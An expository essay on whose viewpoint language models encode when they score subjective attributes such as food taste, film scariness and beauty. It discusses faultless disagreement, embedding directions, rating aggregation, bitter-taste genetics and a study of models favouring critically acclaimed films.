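# Whose taste a model learns: majority opinion and disagreement in representations of subjective attributes

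## Subjective attributes and how models learn them

Language models learn from large amounts of text how words and things relate to one another. They also learn about qualities on which people differ, such as how sweet a food is, how scary a film is or how beautiful a picture is. Researchers can extract these qualities from a model as numbers, which developers use to recommend films, filter image collections and train other models. In *Ranking Entities along Conceptual Space Dimensions with LLMs*, Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2024) used language models to rank foods, films and books by such qualities. They cautioned that people may have different points of view on these features, so the extracted representations are "biased and, at best, can only represent a majority opinion".

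The caution contains two claims, that the numbers are biased towards somebody's view and that, at best, this is the majority's view. Either could be wrong. A model might match film critics but not the public, and so fall short of the majority view. A method that keeps every rater's answer might represent more than the majority view. Existing measures of taste, film, emotion and beauty test both claims, as do newer methods that record disagreement.

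### What makes an attribute subjective

A subjective attribute is a quality that competent people can disagree about without any of them making a factual mistake. Scariness, tastiness and beauty are subjective attributes, unlike the length of a river.

Philosophers call such cases "faultless disagreement". Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* (2004) defines it as a case where one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. People who disagree about whether sardines are tasty don't assume that one of them is mistaken, as they would if they disagreed about how many people were in a room.

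Kölbel gives a short proof that faultless disagreement cannot exist. If sardines are tasty, the person who denies it believes something untrue, and if they are not, the person who affirms it does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of the two has made a mistake. Kölbel avoids this conclusion by adopting relativism about truth. A realist can accept the proof and reply that both people tasted the sardines and reasoned without error, although one of them holds a false belief. Kölbel finds that reply puzzling because it means that a flawless method can lead to a false belief. The definition of a subjective attribute given above works on either view, since it requires only that no further fact about the sardines would settle the disagreement.

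In *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste*, the linguist Peter Lasersohn (2005) works out what it would mean for truth to be relative in sentences with words such as "fun" and "tasty". He argues that "tasty" does not mean "tasty to me", because if John calls the chili tasty and Mary answers "No, it isn't", she contradicts him. If the word did mean that, they would be talking past each other, as if John had said "I'm a doctor" and Mary had replied "No, I'm not a doctor". Lasersohn also rejects the reading "tasty to most people". If Mary has ridden a roller coaster and disliked it, John will not convince her that it is fun by showing her a survey, and a person can sensibly call something fun while adding that most people would hate it.

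In Lasersohn's solution, the sentence has the same content for everyone, but its truth also depends on a "judge". Standard theories evaluate a sentence at a time $t$ and in a possible world $w$. Lasersohn adds the judge, an individual $u$, so the content of a sentence is a function from triples $(u, t, w)$ to true or false. "The chili is tasty" can be true with John as judge and false with Mary as judge. John and Mary still contradict each other, because no triple makes both of their sentences true. For a factual predicate such as "contains pork", Lasersohn stipulates that changing the judge doesn't affect whether the sentence is true.

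People usually take themselves as the judge, which Lasersohn calls an autocentric perspective. Sometimes they take someone else as the judge (an exocentric perspective), as when a father says the merry-go-round was fun, meaning fun for his two-year-old. They can also take an acentric perspective, which has no judge, and then the sentence has no truth value.

A model's tastiness score of 0.8 for a dish doesn't specify a judge. To find out whose point of view the model encodes, we can ask which people, as judges, would make its scores correct. Lasersohn's point about surveys also applies here. A score that tracks the majority predicts the result of a poll, which differs from tastiness as people ordinarily use the word.

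Studies disagree about whether ordinary people see such judgements as faultless. Cova and colleagues surveyed over 2,000 people in 19 countries and concluded that most do not treat their own judgements of beauty as valid for everyone. By contrast, participants in Andow (2022) seemed to think that aesthetic judgements can be correct or incorrect, though perhaps only relative to very specific circumstances. Kaiser and Rudin (2021) found that the answer depends on the word, the speaker, and the participant's own attitudes to the domain. A developer therefore cannot use a list of adjectives to determine which attributes are subjective.

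### Intensity, liking and evaluation

Ratings of intensity, liking and evaluation use similar scales but measure different things. Intensity is the strength of a sensation ("How bitter is it?"), liking is the pleasure a person takes in it ("How tasty is it?"), and evaluation is a judgement of quality ("How good is it?").

People who perceive similar sweetness can differ over whether it is pleasant. *Sweet-taste liking is associated with preference for less risky and immediate rewards* reports an experiment with 100 people and five strengths of sugar solution. The experimenters sorted participants into 28 sweet-likers and 72 sweet-dislikers by how much they liked the strongest solution. The likers rated its sweetness at 159 on average and the dislikers at 162, which was not a significant difference. Their average liking ratings were +51 and −16. The sorting explains part of the gap in liking,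 but not the agreement on sweetness.

Sometimes people differ in the sensation itself. About 75% of people find the compounds PTC and PROP moderately to intensely bitter, while the other 25% taste little or nothing, according to *A Population-Based Approach to Study the Impact of PROP Perception*. One gene for a bitter taste receptor explains much of this difference. *Association between Genetic Variation in the TAS2R38 Bitter Taste Receptor* reports that, among 79 people in Japan, carriers of the "taster" variant were ten to fifty times more sensitive to PROP than people without it. Someone who calls a PROP solution tasteless isn't wrong, so even intensity can be a subjective attribute. The variation also affects which foods people like. The review *Genetic Variants Influencing Taste Perception and Food Preferences* cites a finding that people with two copies of the taster variant like rocket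 salad less than people with none.

The majority view can also change with the food and the people sampled. In the sugar-water experiment, 72 of 100 people counted as dislikers of strong sweetness. In *Relationships between Intensity and Liking for Chemosensory Stimuli in Food Models*, which used food samples, more than 60% of tasters fell into a group whose liking rose strongly with the sweetness they perceived. Iatridi, Hayes and Yeomans (2019), in *Quantifying Sweet Taste Liker Phenotypes*, found three patterns of response among 148 young adults, including a steady rise in liking and a rise followed by a fall. A model trained on one of these groups would learn a different rule about sugar from a model trained on another.

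Lasersohn observes that a drinker may defer to a connoisseur about a wine's quality, but would hardly call the wine tasty after disliking it. So when a developer asks raters "how good is this?", some may report their own pleasure and others may guess at expert opinion.

### How an attribute becomes a direction or a score

An embedding represents a word, image or other item as a list of numbers. These numbers are coordinates that place the item at a point, so one can measure distances and directions between items. Training adjusts the numbers until the model performs its task well, such as predicting the next word of a text. Large models use more than a thousand numbers per item.

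An attribute direction is a direction in this space that orders items by an attribute, for example from least to most sweet. An item's score is its dot product with the direction, which is the sum of the item's numbers each multiplied by the matching number of the direction. In an invented example, banana has the embedding (3, 1), cucumber has (1, 2) and the sweet direction is (1, 0). Banana scores 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3 and cucumber scores 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1, so banana ranks as sweeter.

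Finding the direction is the hard part. *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings* (Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert, 2025) describes a common method that takes the average embedding of some sweet foods and subtracts the average embedding of some foods that are not sweet. The result depends heavily on the examples. If banana is the only sweet food on the list, the direction may capture "yellow" instead of "sweet". The paper's alternative is to embed a description such as "a very sweet food" and use that embedding as the direction, after some extra training to align descriptions with foods.

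Opposites offer another route. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, took ten pairs of antonyms for each of 28 scales, such as kind–cruel. For each pair they subtracted one embedding from the other and scaled the difference to length one, and they then averaged the ten results:

$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \frac{\mathbf{a}_j^{+} - \mathbf{a}_j^{-}}{\|\mathbf{a}_j^{+} - \mathbf{a}_j^{-}\|}$$

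Here $\mathbf{a}_j^{+}$ and $\mathbf{a}_j^{-}$ are the embeddings of the two opposites in pair $j$. A word's score is the cosine of the angle between its embedding and $\mathbf{d}$. Across the scales, these scores correlated at 0.3 to 0.7 with average ratings by Americans, where 1 would be a perfect match. *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?* (2026) applies the same technique to the feel of shapes in models that handle images and text together. It points out that subtracting the antonym's embedding cancels a component that nearly all embeddings share.

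Attribute directions overlap. When Kozlowski and colleagues moved the word "winter" towards "beautiful" inside a model, the model also became more likely to associate winter with kindness. In the smallest model they tested, these side effects reached about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned scales. Human ratings overlap in a similar way, since people who call a thing soft also tend to call it kind. When the researchers applied a transformation that separates the directions, the match with human ratings fell by about a fifth. The overlap seems to come from people's habits of association rather than a defect in the model, but it means that a "beautiful" score partly reflects general approval.

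A scoring model takes a more direct path. Developers add a final layer that turns the model's internal state into one number, and then train the whole on human judgements. In one version by Kumar and colleagues, the model gives each item $i$ a score $w_i$, and the chance that item $i$ has more of the attribute than item $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(w_i - w_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a chance of 0.5. Reward models, which score the outputs of other models, commonly learn from comparisons through a formula of this kind.

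The dot product and this formula both take an item and an attribute as inputs, but neither takes Lasersohn's judge. They therefore give one ordering for everybody, however much the raters disagreed.

### Where a viewpoint enters

People's views affect the number at several stages, even if the formula has no term for the judge. The first stage is the text a model learns from. Writers leave out what seems obvious, so "green banana" is more frequent than "yellow banana", as Kumar and colleagues note. Earlier language models reproduced this skew in their predictions about colour, and larger models did much better. A better model can get closer to the right answer about colour, but scariness has no right answer, and a larger model may only reproduce more faithfully the opinions of people who write about films.

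Raters, also called annotators, are the people whose judgements train or test a model. The taste data that Kumar and colleagues used came from twelve experienced food assessors. Their film and book data came from online volunteers and paid crowdworkers, and most items had only one rater. A model that reproduces such a label perfectly has learned one person's opinion, which may not be the majority's. The survey behind the antonym directions was broader, with 1,750 people roughly representative of the United States and about 24 ratings for each word on each scale. A model that agrees with the survey's averages therefore agrees with average opinion in the United States, which may differ from opinion elsewhere.

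Developers make the remaining choices, namely the data, the scale and the cut-off. Kozlowski and colleagues started with 40 scales and dropped twelve, some because they duplicated others and some, including liberal–conservative, because the ratings varied too much for reliable estimates. This was reasonable for their purpose, but it means the reported correlations exclude a scale on which people differed widely. The form of the question also matters, since finer scales produce more variation between raters than yes-or-no labels do, according to *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of the field by Xu and Jurgens (2026).

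Using a cut-off to turn grades into two labels can hide differences between answers. Kellert, Kondury and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation*, had students grade answers to questions about COVID-19 between 0 and 1. To train a simple classifier, the researchers labelled every grade of 0.5 or more "correct" and every lower grade "incorrect", so an answer that covered half of the expected points got the same label as a complete one.

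### One dish and ten raters

Suppose ten people rate a dish from 1 (awful) to 7 (delicious). Six give it a 6 and four give it a 1. A developer who wants a single training label has to aggregate these ratings into one label or score, usually by averaging or majority vote.

If six people rate a dish 6 and four rate it 1, the average is (6 × 6 + 4 × 1) / 10 = 4.0, a rating nobody gave. A dish that all ten people rated 4 would have the same average, so a model trained on averages can't distinguish a dish that divides people from one that everyone finds middling. The majority label, "tasty", is accurate for six people but leaves out the opinions of the other four. The alternative is to keep the rating distribution, which is the share of raters who gave each possible answer. Here, 60% gave a 6 and 40% gave a 1.

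Which of these a model learns depends on its training target and its loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Squared error leads to the mean. If the model outputs a score $s$, the loss is $6(6-s)^2 + 4(1-s)^2$, which is 100 at $s = 6$, 150 at $s = 1$, and lowest at $s = 4$, where it is 60. Training therefore pushes the model towards a rating that no one gave. Absolute error, which adds up the distances without squaring them, leads to the median. The median here is 6, so the model learns the larger group's exact rating and the smaller group has no effect.

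When the training data are labels rather than scores, the usual loss is cross-entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log q_k$, where $p_k$ is the target share of answer $k$ and $q_k$ is the model's prediction. It is lowest when the predictions equal the targets. If the developer first takes a majority vote, the target is 100% "tasty" and the model learns to predict "tasty" with certainty. If the developer passes on the shares, known as soft labels, the model learns to predict 60% and 40%. The loss function is the same in both cases, but the majority vote removes the minority's answers before training begins.

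The choice of aggregation method can reverse a ranking. If all ten people give a second dish a 5, it has a higher average than the first dish, 5.0 to 4.0, but loses a head-to-head vote because six of the ten prefer the first. With a cut-off, a label can depend on a single rating. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the first dish's average is exactly 0.5, so a rule like the one Kellert and colleagues used would label it "tasty". If one of the six had given it a 5 instead of a 6, the label would flip, even though all six would still like the dish. A small panel can also get the majority opinion wrong. If 60% of a population likes the dish, a random panel of ten will have a majority against it about one time in six.

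A distribution can show that four people disliked the dish, but not which four, or whether the same four also disliked the last one. Xu and Jurgens sort methods by what they predict: a consensus label, each annotator's answer, a group's answer or the full distribution. Methods that predict each annotator's answer estimate $p(y \mid x, a)$, the chance that annotator $a$ gives answer $y$ to item $x$. These methods belong to perspectivism, the view that differing labels from different raters are information to keep rather than errors to remove. As Kellert and colleagues use the terms, weak perspectivism only preserves the separate labels, while strong perspectivism also uses them in training and evaluation.

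### Disagreement, error and ambiguity

Some disagreements are not worth preserving because they arise when raters get tired, misread instructions or hurry because their pay depends on volume. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Judgements of taste can also contain mistakes. In one of Kölbel's examples, Bob ranks one film star above another because he has forgotten what the second looked like. Seeing a photograph might change his mind, so this disagreement is not faultless.

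The traditional way to correct for rater error is to use a statistical model that assumes each item has one hidden true label and estimates how often each rater gets it wrong. This suits questions like how many people are in a photograph, but it can do harm when applied to taste. If the same four of ten raters consistently dislike dishes that the other six enjoy, the model assigns all four a high error rate and treats their preferences as unreliability.

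Ambiguity lies in the item or the question. "Orange" may be a fruit or a colour, so two raters may score it differently without disagreeing. Adding context resolves the ambiguity, and Kumar and colleagues do this for models too, by embedding "food item banana" instead of "banana".

Measuring how much each source contributes is difficult. Kellert and colleagues split the variance in their health grades and attributed 33.7% to the question, 1.1% to the annotator and 65.1% to everything else. These figures don't fully support their conclusion that disagreement comes mainly from the difficulty of the questions and not from the annotators. A question that all four annotators graded low would add to the question's share even though they agreed. The annotators were also all undergraduates at one university, so a small annotator share is expected, and a more varied panel might have produced a larger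 one.

The four people who gave the dish a 1 may have thought that 1 was the top of the scale, in which case the developer should correct the ratings or ask again. They may have received cold portions, so that the ten people were not rating the same thing, and then the developer should describe the serving and collect new ratings. Or they may dislike coriander, in which case their ratings should stay as they are. The ten numbers are identical in all three cases. A second tasting or a written reason from each rater would show which explanation is right, but most datasets contain neither.

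## How sweet a food is and how scary a film is: attributes read out of language models

In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), Peter Gärdenfors proposed a geometric theory of meaning in which each thing is a point in a space and each dimension is a quality people can perceive. Colour, for example, has the dimensions hue, saturation and intensity, so three numbers describe a colour. Cognitive scientists use these spaces to explain how people draw analogies and learn new concepts.

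An ordinary embedding also represents things as points, but its thousand or more numbers are unlabelled. In a conceptual space each number has a meaning, so a person can see why two foods lie close together, or ask for one that differs in a single quality. This is the main reason researchers want to extract such spaces from language models. Databases of facts record who directed a film, but they are poor at recording matters of degree, such as how original the film is.

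The older way to build a conceptual space is to ask people for large numbers of judgements, which is practical only in narrow domains such as colour or smell. Using language models would take less human effort, but they learn from text, which often omits obvious facts, such as that bananas are yellow. Researchers call this reporting bias. Taste poses a further problem. In *Cabbage Sweeter than Cake?*, Chatterjee, Gajbhiye and Schockaert (2023) point out that people call grapefruit bitter and bananas sweet, but hardly anyone writes about whether chicken is sweeter than cheese.

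### Three ways to extract a ranking

Chatterjee and colleagues worked with GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, and a dataset that scores 590 foods on six taste qualities. They gave the model a sentence such as "apple tastes sweet" and recorded the probability it assigned to the last word, given the words before it. The higher the probability of "sweet", the sweeter they took the food to be. They compared the resulting order with the human one using Spearman's rank correlation, which for rankings without ties is

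$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of foods and $d_i$ is the difference between food $i$'s positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. The largest version of GPT-3, called davinci, reached 0.55 for sweetness and 0.27 for bitterness. The smallest reached 0.18 and 0.16.

Some of davinci's errors were large. Fruit cake ranked 41st for sweetness in the human scores and cooked green cabbage 512th, but davinci ranked the cake 265th and the cabbage 49th. Reporting bias may be the cause, since the method measures how likely the word "sweet" is in a sentence, and few people write that cake tastes sweet. The wording of the prompt also affected the results. Adding "it is known that" before the sentence lowered the correlation for umami (savouriness) from 0.57 to 0.50.

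A much smaller model, DeBERTa, did better on sweetness, at 0.69. The researchers had trained it further on about 51,000 examples that paired things with properties the things do or don't have. None of those properties concerned sweetness, so the model had probably learned about sweet foods earlier, from ordinary text. The extra training seems to have made that knowledge easier to extract.

In 2024, Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further) on yes-or-no comparisons between two items, such as "Does banana taste sweeter than chicken?" They tested each model on a domain that its fine-tuning had left out. With three worked examples but no fine-tuning, the open model Llama 3 chose the sweeter food in 52% of pairs, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning on facts such as the lengths of rivers raised this to 64%, and fine-tuning on subjective film and book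 tags such as "scary" and "quirky" raised it to 76%. The tags contain no information about food, so the model must have learned its ordering of foods mostly from its original training text.

Comparisons still have to become a ranking. The 590 foods form 173,755 pairs, too many to ask about, so the researchers sampled up to 30 comparisons per food. One way to combine the answers is to give food $i$ the score

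$$w_i = \frac{\text{wins}_i - \text{losses}_i}{\text{comparisons}_i}$$

Another method, which worked slightly better, searches for scores that put the winner of each comparison above the loser by the widest possible margin. With it, Llama 3 reached rank correlations of 0.66 for sweetness and 0.45 for bitterness.

In the 2024 study, the researchers also asked GPT-4 yes-or-no questions, without fine-tuning it. GPT-4 declined to answer about 4% of the book comparisons, typically replying that the question had no answer, but almost none of the comparisons of size, height or taste. The researchers replaced each refusal with a random yes or no because they needed an answer to every question to calculate accuracy. But refusing to say whether one book is more beautiful than another may be reasonable. It matches Lasersohn's acentric perspective, from which a claim that one is more beautiful has no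 truth value.

Comparisons give an order but no distances, and they are slow for thousands of items. In 2025, Kumar and colleagues avoided both problems with their description-based direction. The description stands for a prototype, such as "a very sweet food", and an item's score is

$$s(e, f) = \text{emb}(\gamma(e)) \cdot \text{emb}(\gamma(f))$$

Here $e$ is the item, $f$ is the quality, $\gamma$ turns either into words (such as "food item banana"), and $\text{emb}$ gives the embedding of those words.

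Without further training this barely worked, with an average accuracy of 53.5% on pairs of foods, because general descriptions and particular foods lie in different parts of the embedding space. To bring them together, the researchers had GPT-4o generate examples and used 123 properties, each with seven things that have the property and four descriptions that don't fit. For "long river", the examples include the Nile and the Amazon, and the wrong descriptions include "short river" and "small city". Training then reduced the loss

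$$-\log \frac{\exp(\mathbf{p}_0 \cdot \mathbf{c}/T)}{\sum_{k=0}^{4}\exp(\mathbf{p}_k \cdot \mathbf{c}/T)}$$

where $\mathbf{c}$ is the average embedding of the seven examples, $\mathbf{p}_0$ is the embedding of the right description, $\mathbf{p}_1$ to $\mathbf{p}_4$ are those of the wrong ones, and $T$ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates them. The loss falls as the examples move closer to the right description than to the wrong ones. The researchers added a second loss based on rankings from other domains.

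After this training, an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 averaged 72.7% across the six tastes. Its scores had a Pearson correlation with the human ratings of 0.75 for sweetness and 0.28 for bitterness. Pearson's correlation compares the scores themselves, while Spearman's compares only their ranks.

The choice of training examples can reflect a particular viewpoint. One of the 123 properties is "influential artist", and its seven examples are Picasso, Leonardo da Vinci, Van Gogh, Monet, Michelangelo, Rembrandt and Warhol, all European or American men. Training pushes away the description "unpopular artist", among others, although an artist can influence others without being popular. A few such examples probably have little effect on the model's judgments of sweetness, but they could matter if a developer used the same model to rank artists.

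### Who supplied the ground truth

Machine learning researchers test a model against a set of answers called the "ground truth". For the taste data, these are the ratings of the twelve food assessors. *Creation of a food taste database using an in-home profile method* (2014) describes how Martin and colleagues collected them. The assessors trained in a laboratory for 55 hours, then spent eight months at home rating the foods they normally ate. They used standard intensity scales for salty, sweet, sour and bitter, and new scales for umami and fattiness. The list of foods leans towards French ones and includes reblochon, petit suisse and andouillette sausage.

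The panellists rated what they normally ate, so the database may underrepresent people who avoid a food. Someone who finds chicory unbearably bitter is unlikely to eat it often and so would not rate it.

For the film data, annotators scored from 1 to 5 how well a tag such as "scary" fitted a film. Most films and books had only one rater, so a model's mistakes on these tags are hard to interpret. In the 2024 study, one model ranked the animated film *Spirited Away* as much scarier than its human score indicated, and *Super Size Me*, a documentary about eating fast food, as much less scary. A young child might agree with the model about *Spirited Away*, and the annotator may have found the documentary's health message alarming.

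The music dataset is the broadest, with 517 listeners and 364 excerpts. The listeners reported the emotions they themselves felt, such as nostalgia or tension, but the test uses a single value per emotion for each excerpt. The prototype method's correlations with these values ranged from 0.23 for wonder to 0.51 for tenderness.

### What training does to a panel's disagreement

Selecting and training a taste panel reduces disagreement before anyone records a rating. Ares and Varela report in *Trained vs. consumer panels for analytical testing* that about 30% of volunteers fail the screening because they are not sensitive or reliable enough. Those who pass learn a shared vocabulary and how to set their own preferences aside.

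The panel leader then tells individuals how their scores compare with the group's. In *A Comparison of Two Sensory Panels*, Elgaard, Mielby and colleagues (2019) studied a version in which a screen immediately shows tasters whether they have hit a target range. The targets came from an expert beer panel for one group of eight tasters, and from the group's own averages in the previous session for another group of nine. All the tasters had experience, but the nine tasters' scores initially covered almost the whole 100-point scale, so the researchers had to set the target range by hand, at 10 points on either side of the average. The spread fell by similar amounts in both panels over the training sessions.

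When panellists are trained to match their panel's own average, training reduces the differences between them, and averaging the final ratings removes the rest. Panels that use the Spectrum method, from which the taste database took its scales, can also reach agreement by discussion. *A Standardized Aroma Lexicon and Sensory Wheel* describes a panel for Korean soybean paste in which seven panellists refined the reference intensities until they agreed.

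Much of this is legitimate. If two people have the same sensation but one writes 5 and the other 7, training them to use the scale the same way removes an error. But feedback can't distinguish this case from one where the sensations differ. A person who tastes almost no bitterness in a beer could learn that 40 is the expected answer and start giving it.

Two findings suggest that panel averages are still useful. In *Training of a Dutch and Malaysian sensory panel*, Teo, van Langeveld and colleagues (2018) gave panels in the two countries 56 to 63 hours of training. The panels produced similar taste profiles for 19 foods, with most of the significant differences below 10 points. This similarity could reflect shared perception or shared training, and the panels did not reach agreement on every attribute of the reference foods. Ares and Varela cite several studies without this ambiguity, in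 which untrained consumers, on average, found the same differences between products as trained panels did. Individual consumers varied widely, especially on complex qualities such as creaminess. A trained panel may therefore estimate average intensity well but give little idea of how far people differ from that average.

### The case of bitterness

Bitterness had the lowest correlation of the six tastes for both the best model in the 2024 study and the prototype method in 2025. It is also the taste with the best-documented differences between people. *A Population-Based Approach to Study the Impact of PROP Perception* reports that a quarter of people taste little or nothing in the compound PROP, another quarter, known as supertasters, find it extremely bitter, and the remaining half fall in between.

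The difference extends to real food. In *Bitter Taste Identifies Poisons in Foods* (2006), Mari Sandell and Paul Breslin tested 35 adults with different variants of the bitter receptor gene TAS2R38. The adults rated 17 vegetables that contain glucosinolates, compounds found in broccoli, kale and turnip, and 11 plant foods that don't, such as endive and spinach. People with two copies of the sensitive variant rated the glucosinolate vegetables 60% more bitter than people with two copies of the insensitive one. The groups did not differ in their ratings of the other foods.

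Two people can therefore disagree about which food is more bitter, as well as about how bitter each one is. In an invented example, a person with the insensitive variant rates kale 20 for bitterness and endive 25. A person with the sensitive variant finds kale 60% more bitter but endive the same, and so rates them 32 and 25. Endive is more bitter to the first person and kale to the second, so no single ranking is right for both.

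Mohd Nor, Mullick and colleagues (2023), in *Consumer Liking of Turnip Cooked by Different Methods*, gave the same turnip dishes to a trained panel of ten and to 74 consumers. The panel supplied one average bitterness score for each dish. Consumers with two sensitive copies of a taste gene rated bitterness at 27.6 on average, compared with 16.4 for those with two insensitive copies. The difference between those two groups was of borderline statistical significance, but the gene's overall effect on bitterness ratings was significant.

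A gene test would not be enough to find the right score for each person. In *Differential Activation of TAS2R4 May Recover Ability to Taste Propylthiouracil*, Nolden, Behrens and colleagues (2024) found that the receptor gene TAS2R38 explained about 29% of the variation in how bitter 243 people found propylthiouracil. A second receptor gene explained 7 to 8%, and people with the same TAS2R38 variants still differed widely.

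An accurate bitterness score also wouldn't show whether a person will like the food. In the turnip study, people who perceived more bitterness liked the taste less, but the gene had no significant effect on liking. *Correlation Between the TAS2R38 Genetic Polymorphism, PROP Perception and Eating Habits* (Rondini, Parri and colleagues, 2026) found no link between the gene and how much 200 Italian adults liked 23 bitter foods and drinks, though older participants liked them more. The lack of a genetic link conflicts with the earlier finding about rocket salad, so any effect of the gene on preference is probably small or limited to certain foods.

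With twelve raters, the mix of tasters could affect the average. If a quarter of people are non-tasters, a random panel of twelve would include at most one non-taster about one time in six, and five or more equally often. The panel for the taste database was not a random sample, and the published averages do not show its make-up. The low scores for bitterness may reflect the mix of tasters, but bitterness may also be harder to learn from text. Many foods also have little bitterness, so their order near the bottom of the scale may be close to arbitrary.

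### Why subjective attributes get lower scores

The 2025 study by Kumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from that year, by asking it to compare pairs of items without fine-tuning. The table shows how often its answers matched the reference data, where guessing would give 50%.

| Attribute | Source of the reference answers | GPT-4.1's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Film tags | Annotators, mostly one per item | 72.1% |
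| Book tags | Annotators, mostly one per item | 67.1% |
| Size | Ready-made pairs, such as an ant and a bird | 98.2% |
| Height | Ready-made pairs | 97.0% |
| Mass | Weights of 49 household objects | 64.5% |

The model did far better on size and height than on the tags, but its accuracy for mass was lower than for either set of tags. Factual attributes are therefore not always easier for the model than matters of opinion. The mass data originally came with photographs, and the names alone may not identify an object well enough to judge its weight.

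The label may be noisy, because a single annotator can be careless or misunderstand a tag. The annotator may instead have answered sincerely and disagreed with most other people. In both cases, even a model that knew the majority view perfectly would get some answers "wrong". Suppose that a share $q_k$ of people would place the first item of pair $k$ above the second, and that one randomly chosen person supplies the reference answer. Over $N$ pairs, the highest accuracy a model can expect is

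$$A_{\max} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\max(q_k,\, 1-q_k)$$

If people split 72 to 28 on every pair, a perfect model of the majority would score 72%, about what GPT-4.1 scored on films. The limit may be lower than that, because the ratings for the two films in a pair often came from different people, and one annotator's 4 for "scary" may mean the same as another's 5.

The third possibility, missing knowledge, has some support. GPT-4.1 scored higher than the older GPT-4o on the same labels, by about 5 points on films and 6 on books, so the labels alone can't explain GPT-4o's scores. On taste, GPT-4.1's average was slightly below the prototype method's 72.7%, even though the reference ratings came from a trained panel and should contain much less noise and disagreement than the tags. Missing knowledge of taste, or the difficulty of separating foods with nearly equal ratings, must account for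 much of that shortfall.

On film tags, two much smaller models that used the prototype method scored 71.1% and 72.5%, almost the same as GPT-4.1, which may mean that the labels allow no higher score. On book tags, the same two models scored 61.6% and 58.0%, well below GPT-4.1, so differences in the models' knowledge seem to matter more there.

The choice of pairs also affects the comparison between facts and opinions. An ant and a bird differ greatly in size, but two randomly chosen films may be about equally quirky. A fair comparison would need pairs of similar difficulty.

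Researchers could separate these explanations by asking perhaps twenty people to rate both items in every pair, then asking the same people again a few weeks later. The labels are noisy if individuals often reverse their answers, and the disagreement is real if they repeat their answers but differ from one another. The pairs on which nearly everyone agrees could then be used to test the model, since errors on them mean that it lacks information about the items or represents the attribute incorrectly. An easier first step would be to run newer models on the existing film tags. If they also stop near 72%, the labels are probably limiting the results.

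### Uses and the people they serve badly

Kumar and colleagues suggested in 2024 that conceptual spaces could let people refine a recommendation with a request such as "like this movie, but more kids-friendly". A system could look for films that are close to the chosen one in most dimensions but score higher on suitability for children. The same approach could find a less bitter vegetable or explain a recommendation using named qualities.

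Suitability for children was not among the 38 film tags in the study, so the tests do not show whether a model would rank films for suitability as parents would. Results for other everyday qualities are discouraging. Asked which presents suited a ten-year-old girl, a fine-tuned Llama 3 ranked lip gloss third, ahead of a puppy and a guitar. For choosing a primary school, it ranked the alumni network first, parents' income second and the school's location last. The researchers treated such rankings as failures of common sense. Some also reflect a view of what girls want or what schools are for, and would be poor advice for a family that does not share that view.

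Named dimensions can also miss requirements that matter more to the user than taste. When the researchers used the prototype method to match recipes to requests, it did poorly on conditions such as "lactose-free" and "without cranberry sauce". Its accuracy was 67.6% over 500 requests with five options each, while the same underlying model reached 89.4% when it answered the original questions directly.

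Some users could correct for a dimension that differs from their own. A person who finds every film scarier than the raters did can ask for a milder one than they otherwise would. This doesn't work when the person would rank the items in a different order from the raters. In the invented example above, endive is more bitter than kale for the insensitive eater. A system that has learned this order would offer kale to anyone who wants something less bitter than endive, including the sensitive eater, who finds kale more bitter.

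## Which films models prefer: critics' choices against box-office hits

Most film tags such as "scary" come from a single annotator, so they can't show whether a model's judgments match the public's. Choices between films are a better test because critics publish lists of great films and cinemas report their takings. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) used both records to test eight language models, which had to choose between two films at a time. All eight tended to choose the critics' films, including ones that relatively few people have seen.

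### Volume of discussion or prestige

Either result was plausible. People write far more about blockbusters than about arthouse films from the 1960s, so a model that favours whatever it has read most about should prefer the hits. But some films that never sold many tickets receive praise in reviews, lists of great films and university courses. A model that learns how people judge films, as well as how often they mention them, should prefer the acclaimed ones.

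*Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much text about different things appears in the public training data of OLMo, an open language model. Models' judgements of popularity followed the amount of text more closely than they followed popularity on Wikipedia, especially in larger models. But a model can judge one film to be more popular than another without preferring the more popular one.

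Evidence suggests that text also reflects which things people consider prestigious. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019), in *The Geometry of Culture*, looked for social class in word embeddings, including some they trained on text from millions of twentieth-century books. They built an affluence direction from pairs of opposites such as "rich" and "poor". In an embedding of news articles, opera lay towards the upper-class end and hip hop towards the working-class end. They also asked 398 Americans to rate how upper-class 59 things were, including foods, sports and occupations. Across three embeddings, the positions of these things along the affluence direction correlated with the ratings at 0.53 to 0.58.

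They built separate directions for social status and cultivated taste. In books from the start of the century, these were the two most closely aligned with affluence. They caution that the people who write such books are a "relatively elite" group, so the directions may not reflect how other people see class. An embedding can also place opera near wealth without ranking it above hip hop, so finding out whether a model favours prestigious works requires asking it to choose.

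### Eight models and 200 films

Jee and Shaw measured critical acclaim with *They Shoot Pictures, Don't They?*, a ranking of 1,000 films that combines many critics' lists and ballots, and commercial success with Box Office Mojo's ranking of films by worldwide revenue. They selected the 40 films that appeared in both rankings ("acclaimed hits"), 80 that appeared only in the critics' ranking ("acclaimed films") and 80 that appeared only in the revenue ranking ("hits"). The groups differ in how many users have rated their films out of ten on IMDb.

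| Group | Films | In English | Median IMDb votes | Median IMDb rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acclaimed films | 80 | 12 | 26,432 | 7.81 |
| Hits | 80 | 69 | 312,582 | 6.98 |
| Acclaimed hits | 40 | 37 | 1,242,591 | 8.30 |

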